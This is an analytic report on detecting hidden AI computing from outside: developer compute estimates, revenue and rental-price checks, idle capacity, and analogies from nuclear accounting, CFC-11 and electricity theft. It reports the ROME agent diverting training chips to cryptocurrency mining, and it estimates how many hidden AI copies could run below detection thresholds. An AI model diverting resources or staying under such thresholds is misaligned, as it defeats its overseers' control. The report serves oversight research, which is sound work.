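Records of demand are the only outside evidence that bears on rented capacity (case b) or diverted capacity (case c). A hidden tenant pays rent but doesn't change how a data center looks, and an AI system that diverts chips inside a company leaves fewer for the company's other work. The records include estimates of how much computing each developer uses, company revenue, and the price of renting a chip.

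### How much five developers use

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing five leading AI developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
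| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | a power estimate by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's statements about its data centers |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's operating capacity of 16 million H100e if chips start running one quarter after sale, or 51% of 12 million if they take two quarters. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half. Everyone else used between 6 and 10 million H100e, a range due entirely to uncertainty about the installation delay.

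To estimate OpenAI's computing, Epoch AI starts from the company's 1.9 gigawatts, assumes that its chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling, and divides by the power each type needs. It allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads. In that case OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e, about 700,000 fewer than if the figure excludes those overheads.

Spending provides a partial check. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing its spending rate at the end of the year by rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, only 6% below the estimate from power. But for the end of 2024, the same two methods gave 506,000 and 384,000 H100e, so the close match a year later may be partly luck.

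Anthropic has not published a power figure, so Epoch AI relies on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. If both companies had paid the same price per H100e and their spending had grown in the same way during the year, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e instead of 1.19 million. Epoch AI suggests innocent reasons for the gap, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year.

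The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are weaker because each parent company uses its chips for many purposes. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, and Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 32% to 67%, or 1.1 to 2.3 million. The evidence on this share is hard to reconcile. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, while SemiAnalysis attributes about 40% of all Google's compute to DeepMind's training. Those figures would leave only 10% for Google's consumer AI products, its advertising systems and everything else.

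Meta uses large AI models to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab accounts for 33% to 81% of the company's operating compute. It bases this estimate partly on offhand remarks by industry analysts on a podcast and describes it as "vibe-sy". Meta could move more than 800,000 H100e between its lab and its advertising business without contradicting the public evidence.

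SpaceXAI's interval is much narrower because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips its Colossus data centers contain. But Epoch AI assumes that SpaceXAI used all of them until Anthropic began renting some in May 2026. The narrow interval therefore reflects uncertainty about the hardware. If someone had diverted 50,000 of those chips, the estimate would have counted them as SpaceXAI's own use.

### Research and borrowed models

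Only part of a developer's computing serves customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research, which includes training. At that split, research would have used about 870,000 H100e at the end of the year. Research produces no sales, and outsiders have no figure for how much compute it should use. If someone inside a company ran a hidden deployment and recorded it as research, the company's customer numbers and revenue would look normal.

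Amazon, Google and Microsoft host other developers' models and sell access to them, so an analyst who added up developers and cloud companies separately could easily count some chips twice or miss them. Epoch AI probably leaves the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models out of OpenAI's total, and thinks this computing could be as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, or about 440,000 H100e. It includes the equivalent computing for Anthropic, roughly 10% of that company's total, because Anthropic pays for it.

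### A threshold for the five developers

If the errors follow a bell curve, dividing the widths of the 90% intervals by 3.29 gives standard errors that range from about 45,000 H100e for SpaceXAI to 470,000 for DeepMind. If the five errors are independent, the standard error of the total, in millions of H100e, is:

**√(0.28² + 0.47² + 0.27² + 0.31² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.69**

For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, the threshold is 3.29 times that, or about 2.3 million H100e. This is 37% of the five developers' combined use and, by Epoch AI's median estimates, more than any one of them had.

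The errors are probably correlated. The estimates for Google and Meta use the same ownership data and similar assumptions about installation delays, and the estimate for Anthropic uses chip specifications from the OpenAI model. The threshold would be 3.1 million if every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.3, and 4.5 million, about three-quarters of the total, if all five errors were perfectly correlated.

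Some errors could also cancel. Google rents chips to Anthropic, so if it rented them more than Epoch AI believes, the estimate for DeepMind would be too high and the one for Anthropic too low. Epoch AI (2026) acknowledges "some guesswork" in the ranges it feeds into its models, so the intervals could be too narrow or too wide.

Even the 2.3 million figure holds only if the analyst knows the world's operating capacity and all other lawful use exactly. Suppose the analyst were 90% sure that this other use was between 7.5 and 12.5 million H100e, a standard error of 1.5 million. The installation delay adds a further standard error of 1.2 million. The combined standard error is then about 2 million and the threshold is 6.7 million, more than the five developers used in total.

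By early December 2026 the world had about 40 million H100e in operation, 2.5 times as many as a year earlier. If the five developers' errors grew in proportion, the threshold of 2.3 million would now be about 5.7 million, and the threshold for fully shared errors would be about 11 million.

All these figures apply to hidden use outside the five developers' totals. To detect capacity diverted within one developer's total, an analyst would also need to estimate, from usage or revenue, how much computing that developer's known work requires.

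### Checking use against tokens and revenue

Token counts are a poor basis for such an estimate. The world's known traffic is about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or roughly 5 billion a second. Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion output tokens a second, assuming about eight input tokens for each output token, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's findings. At that ratio, the known traffic includes fewer than 600 million output tokens a second and would need only about 3% of those chips.

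The other 97% aren't necessarily doing anything secret. Commercial models may need far more computing per token, many requests have much longer inputs, and the chips also do research and training. An analyst who doesn't know how much each of these contributes can't say how much computing remains unexplained.

Revenue has the advantage that companies and investors watch it closely. A simple conversion is:

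**chips serving customers = revenue × share spent on inference ÷ yearly cost of one H100e**

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, but the company's own figure was about $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traces the difference to sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies.

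Suppose OpenAI and its partners spend 40% of revenue on inference and pay $2 an hour per H100e, or $17,520 a year. Then $70 billion in revenue corresponds to 1.6 million H100e, and $50 billion to 1.14 million. An analyst who switched from the higher revenue figure to the lower one would count about 460,000 fewer H100e as explained, even though actual chip use was the same.

The higher figure better reflects how much people use OpenAI's models, since partner sales also occupy chips, while the lower one better reflects OpenAI's own income. Contract changes can also alter what OpenAI's revenue includes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, but has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. Growth in those sales therefore no longer appears in OpenAI's revenue.

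Diverted chips would add to a company's computing costs but not its revenue, so its costs might rise faster than its revenue, but this often happens in the AI industry anyway. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly as much as its annualized revenue that autumn and three times what it had spent in 2025. At $2 an hour, 100,000 diverted H100e would cost $1.75 billion a year, or 3.5% of that budget. An outsider could not distinguish this spending from the cost of a larger research programme or more generous limits for free users.

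### Why a paying customer looks explained

Computing that a customer pays for counts as explained use, whatever it is for. Suppose someone buys enough of Anthropic's output to keep 100,000 H100e busy with a hidden deployment. Anthropic's revenue rises, it rents more chips to meet the demand, and the next estimate of its computing includes them. Supply and explained use rise by the same amount, so the residual doesn't change.

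If the customer rents chips directly from a cloud company, those chips are among the 6 to 10 million H100e that analysts have not assigned to a leading developer. Lawful customers already account for a large but unknown share of these.

The large sums involved might make unexplained computing easier to detect. Renting a million H100s at $2.35 an hour each, the price on a one-year contract in March 2026, would cost about $20.6 billion a year, more than OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025. Customers that big can show up in other companies' accounts. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had generated a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI infers from OpenAI's description of itself that this company was OpenAI.

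Revenue disclosures reveal less about smaller customers. CoreWeave reported that two customers provided 45% and 20% of its $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and that no other provided more than 10%. It did not name the two, but Epoch AI thinks they were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. A customer just below 10% would be paying about $800 million a year, enough to rent nearly 39,000 H100s at the March price. Investors would learn nothing about that customer from the disclosure, and even if a customer were named, they would not know what it used the computing for.

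### The argument from shortage

A more promising argument is that somebody should notice diverted chips when all capacity is sold. A chip doing hidden work then cannot serve a paying customer, so the company loses income, its service slows, or it has to rent replacements at a high price.

Computing was scarce in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that providers had no chips of any type left to rent on demand. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. It also quotes OpenAI's finance chief on projects the company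 was not pursuing because it lacked computing.

At the March price, 100,000 H100s would earn about $5.6 million a day. An operator with customers waiting would have a strong reason to find out why that many chips were unavailable, and might find the answer in its job logs. The argument is therefore somewhat persuasive when applied inside a company, as long as the people who check the logs are not the ones hiding the work.

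Outsiders would see only the symptoms of diverted chips, such as outages, and a chip shortage already explains those. The investor Tunguz (2026) blamed a lack of chips for outages at Anthropic and cancelled products at OpenAI in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*. If diverted chips had caused some of those outages, they would have looked the same from outside.

Rental prices might reveal a hidden user if it took enough chips off the market. Suppose that removing 1% of the world's computing raises rents by 2%. A hidden deployment of 500,000 H100e, about 3% of the capacity operating at the end of 2025, would then raise rents by about 6%. Ordinary swings are much bigger. The Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that H100 rents on the trading platform Ornn rose 22%, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour, in the month to early September 2026. On the same assumption,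 a hidden user would have had to take 11% of the world's capacity to move rents that far, which is about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025 or 4.4 million now.

Rents could respond more strongly to lost capacity than in this example, because long contracts tie up many chips and a shortage then falls on the few still for rent. But rents would then also respond more strongly to ordinary changes in demand.

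Even the rental price is hard to determine. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, from 36 listings, was $3.53. The advertised price was 29% higher, a gap almost five times the effect of the hypothetical 500,000 hidden H100e.

### Idle chips during a shortage

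The shortage argument also assumes that every chip is busy. A provider can sell all its capacity and still have idle chips, because it must keep some ready for sudden demand.

*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this at Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace, which offers thousands of AI models. About 94% of the 779 models studied were rarely used. They received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of some 30,000 chips, or about 5,300. Each of those chips handled fewer than 0.2 requests a second but could have handled several.

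The waste arises because each model normally needs its own chips, loaded and waiting. If requests arrive at random, the expected number of models in use at any moment is:

**models in use = number of models × (1 − e^(−requests per second for each model × seconds per request))**

In the marketplace data, an unpopular model received 0.037 requests a second, or one every 27 seconds, and each request took about 17 seconds to answer. Of 100 such models, about 47 would be in use at any moment. The chips reserved for the other 53 would be idle, but the operator could not simply remove them, because a different set of models would be idle a minute later.

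Popular models need spare chips too. Xiang and colleagues show that bursts of traffic to one large model, running on a cluster of more than 2,000 chips, exceeded the reserved capacity several times within ten minutes. To answer promptly during such bursts, a provider has to leave some chips underused the rest of the time.

Their system, Aegaeon, reduces the waste by letting up to seven models share a chip and switching between them while they are still generating answers. In a trial of more than three months, it cut the number of chips needed for several dozen models from 1,192 to 213. The operator had assigned the other 979 chips to a lawful purpose but did not need them to serve those customers.

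Hidden work on idle chips would displace few customers, or none if it stopped whenever customers needed the chips. Lost sales would therefore not reveal it, though it would use more electricity and appear in the operator's logs. Epoch AI's estimates would not reveal it either, because they count rented chips as used even when they are idle.

The marketplace is an extreme case, since most developers serve far fewer models and can keep their chips busier. But if only 5% of the world's operating capacity were idle in this way, that would be 2 million H100e now, compared with 800,000 at the end of 2025. A long shortage should reduce the idle share, because operators can sell any idle capacity they find.

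### What slower growth would change

The market had begun to loosen by the end of 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese account of that reporting, says that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. It attributes this to a US export order that left surplus chips in the American market, higher borrowing costs, and delays in building data centers.

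H100 rents, by contrast, had risen by nearly 60% in a year, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which cites a view that tighter credit may explain the increase. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Elon Musk saying that deployments of up to roughly 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. The price of small deployments matters more for detecting hidden inference, because many AI copies can run on separate small groups of servers. That price was falling, but this doesn't rule out a hidden tenant, whose demand might only have slowed the fall. Nobody knows how far the price would have fallen without one.

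Slower growth would make the supply side easier to count. With 40 million H100e in operation and growth of 2.6-fold a year, about 3.3 million more are brought into operation each month, so an error of one month in the estimated installation delay throws the count off by that amount. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same error would throw it off by about 1.4 million. Estimates of what each developer uses would also stay current for longer.

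However, the argument from shortage would be much weaker, because an owner loses no sales by diverting a chip that has no tenant. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027. If they stood empty for a few months, about 50,000 H100e would have a known site and owner but no known user, for an ordinary reason. Unsold servers would also add to the innocent residual, because a chip count can't distinguish them from servers awaiting installation.

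## What has exposed hidden use in practice?

People have uncovered hidden computing many times, but rarely by noticing that totals didn't match. One exception is the chip importer Megaspeed, which had bought far more chips than Nvidia catalogued at its sites. The cases below differ in how large the hidden use was relative to the total, what exposed it, how long that took, and whether ordinary use was growing at the time.

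### Patterns across customer accounts

Some of the best-documented hidden use of a commercial AI service is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are examples of case (b), in which the hidden user looks like an ordinary customer.

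A single prompt from one of these campaigns could look harmless, but the pattern became clear when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also synchronized their traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic then linked each campaign to a company through IP addresses and other request metadata. Outsiders have almost none of these prompt, account, payment and network records.

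Anthropic does not say when the campaigns began, so it is unclear how long they ran before Anthropic noticed them. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

Later counts are larger. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports nearly 29 million exchanges from 25,000 fake accounts between April and June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. The two counts may overlap. Anthropic made its accusation in June but the second count runs into July, so identifying the campaign apparently did not end it immediately.

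A rough calculation suggests that even this campaign used little computing. If each exchange had 25,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, Claude would have produced about 6 billion tokens for the campaign on its busiest day, or 70,000 a second. About 40 Blackwell chips, or 100 H100e, could do this at the speed Epoch AI estimated for the open model Kimi K2.6 with inputs of that length.

If Claude needs ten times as much computing per token, the campaign would have occupied about 1,000 H100e at its peak. That is less than 0.1% of the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The 90% interval for that estimate is 875,000 H100e wide, so an outsider could not have detected the campaign from Anthropic's total.

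On the same assumptions, the 151 million exchanges contained about 4 trillion tokens. A Google Cloud customer using that many every three months would be large but not unique, since 35 customers had each used more than 10 trillion tokens in a year by April 2026.

The average account's volume was not unusual either. On the campaign's busiest day, 3,500 accounts would have averaged about 860 exchanges each. One user of a language model can make 500 to 1,000 calls a day or more, according to the security company Sysdig, cited by MSSP Alert. Some accounts may have sent far more, but a limit on each account's volume could easily have missed most of the accounts.

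### Prohibited content and surprising bills

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered prohibited images made through its Azure OpenAI service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. The requests carried customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), an investigation showed that thieves had stolen the keys from several customers. Microsoft sued in December 2024, and its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants in February 2025.

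The complaint does not say when the thefts began or how much computing the thieves used, but it mentions thousands of harmful images. If each image took ten seconds on one chip, 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours, too little to show up in any measure of total computing. Microsoft could find the misuse because its software checks prompts and outputs for harmful content, looks for customers who repeatedly produce it, and passes flagged material to employees.

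Content checks can miss unauthorized use that produces nothing prohibited. Microsoft's investigation also found three people who had gained unlawful access but apparently made nothing that broke its content rules. If they had acted alone, a search for harmful images would probably have missed them. Hidden AI copies that wrote software or answered emails might not produce prohibited content either.

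Bills can quickly expose stolen access to a small customer's account, because the customer's normal use is low and steady. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* describes a company of three developers in Mexico that usually spent about $180 a month on Google services. In two days in February, someone used the company's Gemini API key to run up $82,314 in charges, more than 450 times its usual monthly bill.

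The theft stood out in the customer's account, but $41,000 a day would be only about 0.01% of Google's cloud revenue, which had reached about $330 million a day by the third quarter of 2026.

A bill can expose hidden use only if the person who receives it did not expect the charge. When hidden users pay for their own computing, no one else receives a bill to complain about.

### A firewall alert on training servers

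*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a real example of case (c), in which an AI agent diverted computing from the people training it. The agent, ROME, was being trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn digital money.

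The researchers first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside break-in. But the alerts kept recurring at irregular times over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own logs, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. ROME had used some of the training chips for mining, although none of its tasks called for it.

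The researchers do not report how many chips ROME diverted or for how long. They say the first sign came from security systems, not from training curves, the charts that track a model's progress. Either the diversion was too small to visibly affect those charts, or nobody had recognised its effect.

Hidden inference could be harder to spot than mining. According to MSSP Alert, Sysdig's researchers consider mining easy to identify because it behaves distinctively, whereas lawful and stolen use of a language model both consist of calls to the model. A few extra copies of a model might look like normal work on servers that already run language models. In ROME's case, outsiders could not see the firewall alerts or training logs, and they know about it only because the researchers published it.

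### Hidden mining on a national scale

Cryptocurrency mining has also produced much larger cases of hidden computing. Parshall collects several in an appendix that he says was mostly AI-written. During China's 2021 crackdown on mining, regulators in Jiangsu province found 4,502 internet addresses that were mining by following network traffic to mining pools, where miners combine their work and share the rewards. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public bodies, universities or companies whose machines someone had hijacked.

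In Dagestan, in southern Russia, electricity engineers cut off the internet in two villages without warning. The load on the grid fell by 3.2 megawatts, which they estimated was the power used by about 900 cryptocurrency mining machines. The engineers could distinguish this load from the villages' other consumption only by interrupting the mining.

Outside data revealed one very large case of hidden computing, Bitcoin mining in China. University of Cambridge figures, based on records from mining pools, showed almost no mining there in August 2021, but 22.3% of the world total in September. Cambridge took this as a sign of significant underground activity. That much equipment is unlikely to have started up in a single month, so the August figure probably missed much of it.

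Bitcoin's public records allow anyone to estimate the total computing power of its miners, and mining pools had information about where that power came from. AI inference has no public record of its total and no equivalent of the pools.

### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have long relied on the kind of balance test that outsiders might apply to AI chips. They calculate:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

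The result is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors compare it with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough for a nuclear weapon (8 kilograms for plutonium).

Lyman's 246-kilogram threshold for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant implies that the plant would handle about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would be 75 kilograms, or more than nine significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. To detect the loss of one significant quantity by accounting alone, inspectors would have to reduce the error to about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03%.

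The accounting error at a nuclear plant grows with the size of the plant, but a weapon still takes the same amount of material. Similarly, if a hidden deployment needs a certain number of chips to be dangerous, that number does not rise because the rest of the AI industry has grown.

Gaps in nuclear accounts have often had innocent causes. In January 2003, Japan's government reported that the accounts of its Tokai reprocessing plant had fallen short by 206 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, about 3% of what the plant had separated in that time. By April it had reduced the figure to 59 kilograms by correcting errors in its estimates of how much plutonium had entered the plant and how much had left in waste.

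Accounting did reveal a real loss at the Thorp plant in Sellafield, England. Staff reported a discrepancy in the accounts, and in April 2005 the operator found that a broken pipe had spilled about 83,000 litres of dissolved nuclear fuel into a sealed cell. The leak had probably begun about nine months earlier. The spilled fuel contained some 160 kilograms of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, although none had left the building.

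Nuclear accountants can measure the contents of tanks, analyse samples and stop a plant to take stock. Outsiders can do none of this for the world's AI chips, whose number also grows much faster than a plant's output. Chips are separate objects, so they are easier to count than a liquid, and an inspector with full access could count them exactly. But the count would show only whether any chips were missing, as stolen plutonium would be. It would not detect hidden AI copies running on chips that had never been moved.

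### CFC-11 and a falling baseline

CFC-11 is an ozone-damaging gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required countries to end production by 2010. Old foam still releases the gas, but its concentration in the atmosphere was declining steadily.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, even though countries were reporting almost no production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the north. Using more detailed models, they estimated that changes in the atmosphere might account for up to half of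 the apparent increase.

Finding a major source took another year. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The researchers could not locate the rest, partly because monitoring stations that can trace regional emissions cover only some of the world.

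Scientists detected the rise in emissions without access to any factory's records, which is a real success for outside accounting. But the atmosphere made this much easier by mixing emissions from everywhere, so scientists could estimate the world total from a few remote stations. Lawful production was also close to zero, so new legal business could explain little of the increase.

AI computing offers neither advantage. An industry that grows 2.6-fold a year grows by 25% in less than three months, so an increase as large as the one in CFC-11 emissions would be an ordinary quarter's growth. On a base of 40 million H100e, that is about 10 million. The CFC-11 increase also took more than five years to detect and publish, long enough for AI computing to grow more than a hundredfold at 2.6-fold a year.

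### Stolen electricity in British Columbia

By the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year from BC Hydro, the main utility in British Columbia, Canada. Parshall calculates that this was about 1.6% of the company's sales, and about a seventh of the electricity it recorded as line losses and its own use. Most of the electricity in that category therefore had innocent causes. The same 1.6% share of the AI computing now in operation would be about 640,000 H100e.

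BC Hydro had a rough estimate of total electricity theft long before it could find most of the thieves. A 2006 analysis using three independent methods estimated theft at 500 gigawatt-hours a year, and a later analysis raised the estimate to 850. Between 2006 and 2010, the company recorded only 430 to 594 cases a year. Parshall estimates this was perhaps a tenth of the sites stealing power. If each site used much more electricity for ventilation and cooling than he assumed, there would have been fewer sites, and the share caught could have been more than twice as high.

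BC Hydro later credited its smart-meter programme, which included the energy balance on feeders, with reducing theft by over 80%. But theft had been declining since 2012, and the company began adding the grid devices it needed for that balance to its theft-detection system only in October 2014. It also cut the planned number of measuring points from 30,000 to about 9,000, partly because theft had already fallen.

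Most of the early reduction came from the smart meters themselves and from analysis of meter and transformer data. The feeder balances may have helped later, but they cannot explain most of the 80% reduction. That figure comes from the company, and a political opponent disputed it.

The closest AI equivalent of a customer's electricity meter is a cloud company's record of what each account uses. BC Hydro owned its meters, but an outsider cannot see the cloud company's records. Electricity theft was also easier to define than hidden AI use, because the growers took power without paying. BC Hydro said that more than 60% of cannabis-growing operations stole electricity, so up to 40% may have paid for it. A feeder balance would have missed those paying growers, just as an accounting of AI computing misses a hidden deployment whose computing is paid for.

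### Small cases and slow totals

| Case | Size of hidden use | First signal | Time to detection | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation of Claude | probably under 0.1% of Anthropic's computing | patterns across accounts in the February 2026 cases | unknown; one campaign was still active | rising fast |
| Stolen Azure keys | unknown; thousands of images | prohibited content | unknown | rising |
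| Stolen Gemini key | 450 times the victim's monthly bill, about 0.01% of Google's cloud revenue | the bill | use lasted two days | steady for the victim, rising for Google |
| ROME's mining | unknown | firewall alerts | unknown; alerts recurred over several runs | unknown |
| Thorp leak | 160 kg of plutonium | gap in material accounts | about nine months | limited by the plant's capacity |
| CFC-11 | about 25% of earlier emissions | slower decline in the atmosphere | more than five years | falling |
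| British Columbia theft | about 1.6% of electricity sales | meter and transformer data for most of the early reduction | years | changing slowly |

In the four AI cases, industry growth made little difference to detection, because nobody was looking for a gap in the industry's total computing. The provider or victim noticed something odd about particular accounts, images, charges or network traffic. Such signals can expose very small amounts of computing, but seeing them requires access to private records.

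Totals did reveal something unreported at Thorp and in the atmosphere, but detection took months or years even though both baselines were stable or falling. None of the cases in the table shows a total quickly exposing hidden use while legitimate use was growing several-fold a year.

People can also be better sources than data. Parshall cites 2013 figures from five British electricity suppliers, which got only 8% of their leads on theft from data analysis, compared with 26% from meter readers and 24% from tip-offs, police and other sources. A whistleblower at an AI company might similarly reveal hidden computing that no outside estimate could detect.

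### The cases nobody has found

A list of exposed cases leaves out those that nobody noticed and those that a company noticed but kept private. It also over-represents hidden use that broke a content rule, left a victim with a bill or caused unusual network traffic. A careful customer who paid on time might do none of these things.

The number of undetected cases can sometimes be estimated from separate evidence about the total. Parshall used BC Hydro's estimates of stolen power to calculate that the utility had been catching only a fraction of the thieves. In Iran, the head of the state grid company said that authorities had seized 240,000 mining machines in three years, while a deputy estimated that about 700,000 were still running. If both figures are right, the authorities had found about a quarter of the machines. Nobody has a comparable estimate for hidden AI inference.

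None of the AI cases described here is known to have involved close to a million H100e. This is weak evidence that no such deployment exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is hiding 1 million H100e, and runs a balance test with a standard error of 1 million H100e and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test would raise no alarm 74% of the time if the deployment existed and 95% of the time if it did not. With no alarm, the analyst's estimate should fall only to about 8%.

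## How many AI copies could run below the detection threshold?

The detection thresholds for world totals start at roughly 2 million H100e. The number of AI copies this much hardware could run depends on the model, how fast each copy runs and how much text each one works with.

### Memory and speed

Besides the shared weights, each copy needs memory for data about the text it has read and written so far, which limits how many can run at once:

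**copies that fit = (total memory − memory for the weights) ÷ memory for each copy's text**

The open model Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves at most 140 gigabytes for the text the copies are working with. By Epoch AI's figures, a copy working with 8,000 tokens needs 0.28 gigabytes, so about 500 copies would fit, or about 31 if each worked with 128,000 tokens.

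The copies also share the tokens that the chips can produce each second:

**copies = H100e × tokens per second per H100e ÷ tokens per second per copy**

Speed and memory each limit the number of copies, and the lower limit applies. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 6 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 with 25,000-token inputs. Those chips equal about 8.5 million H100e, so each H100e would produce about 700 tokens a second. Epoch AI treats about 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users find acceptable. At that speed, 10,000 H100e could run 10,000 × 700 ÷ 35 = 200,000 copies, or 20 per H100e. On a rack of 72 GB200 chips, the weights and text would take up less than a third of the memory, so speed is the tighter limit here.

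A benchmark on real hardware gives a similar number. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with inputs averaging 27,000 tokens, and adds agents until the system becomes too slow. Nvidia reports that each of its GB300 chips supported 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, at 30 tokens a second. That is equivalent to 23 agents per H100e.

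An older H200, which counts as one H100e, supported only 1.4 agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) point out in *AgentX* that the H200 has too little memory to serve many copies of such a large model, which is part of the reason. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison* implies that an H200 could serve about 6.5 users at 26 tokens a second if inputs and outputs were only about 1,000 tokens. Nvidia also tuned the GB300 system itself, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and says better settings might raise its score.

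The table applies Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 to different amounts of hidden hardware, assuming Blackwell chips and 35 tokens a second per copy.

| Hidden hardware (H100e) | Share of 16 million operating, end of 2025 | Share of 40 million operating, December 2026 | Copies with 8,000-token inputs | Copies with 25,000-token inputs | Copies with 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
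| 1,000 | 0.006% | 0.0025% | 67,000 | 20,000 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.025% | 670,000 | 200,000 | 17,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 0.25% | 6.7 million | 2 million | 170,000 |
| 1 million | 6% | 2.5% | 67 million | 20 million | 1.7 million |

If the world total grows another 2.6-fold by the end of 2027, 100,000 H100e will be about 0.1% of it but will still run at least as many copies.

The last column is probably too low for agents that work on long tasks. Epoch AI's calculation assumes the model rereads all 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, but an agent can keep most of the earlier text in memory. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 agent sessions at once on eight B300 chips, each with an average of about 112,000 tokens in memory. That is about 19 sessions per H100e, although some of the agents would have been waiting for their tools at any moment.

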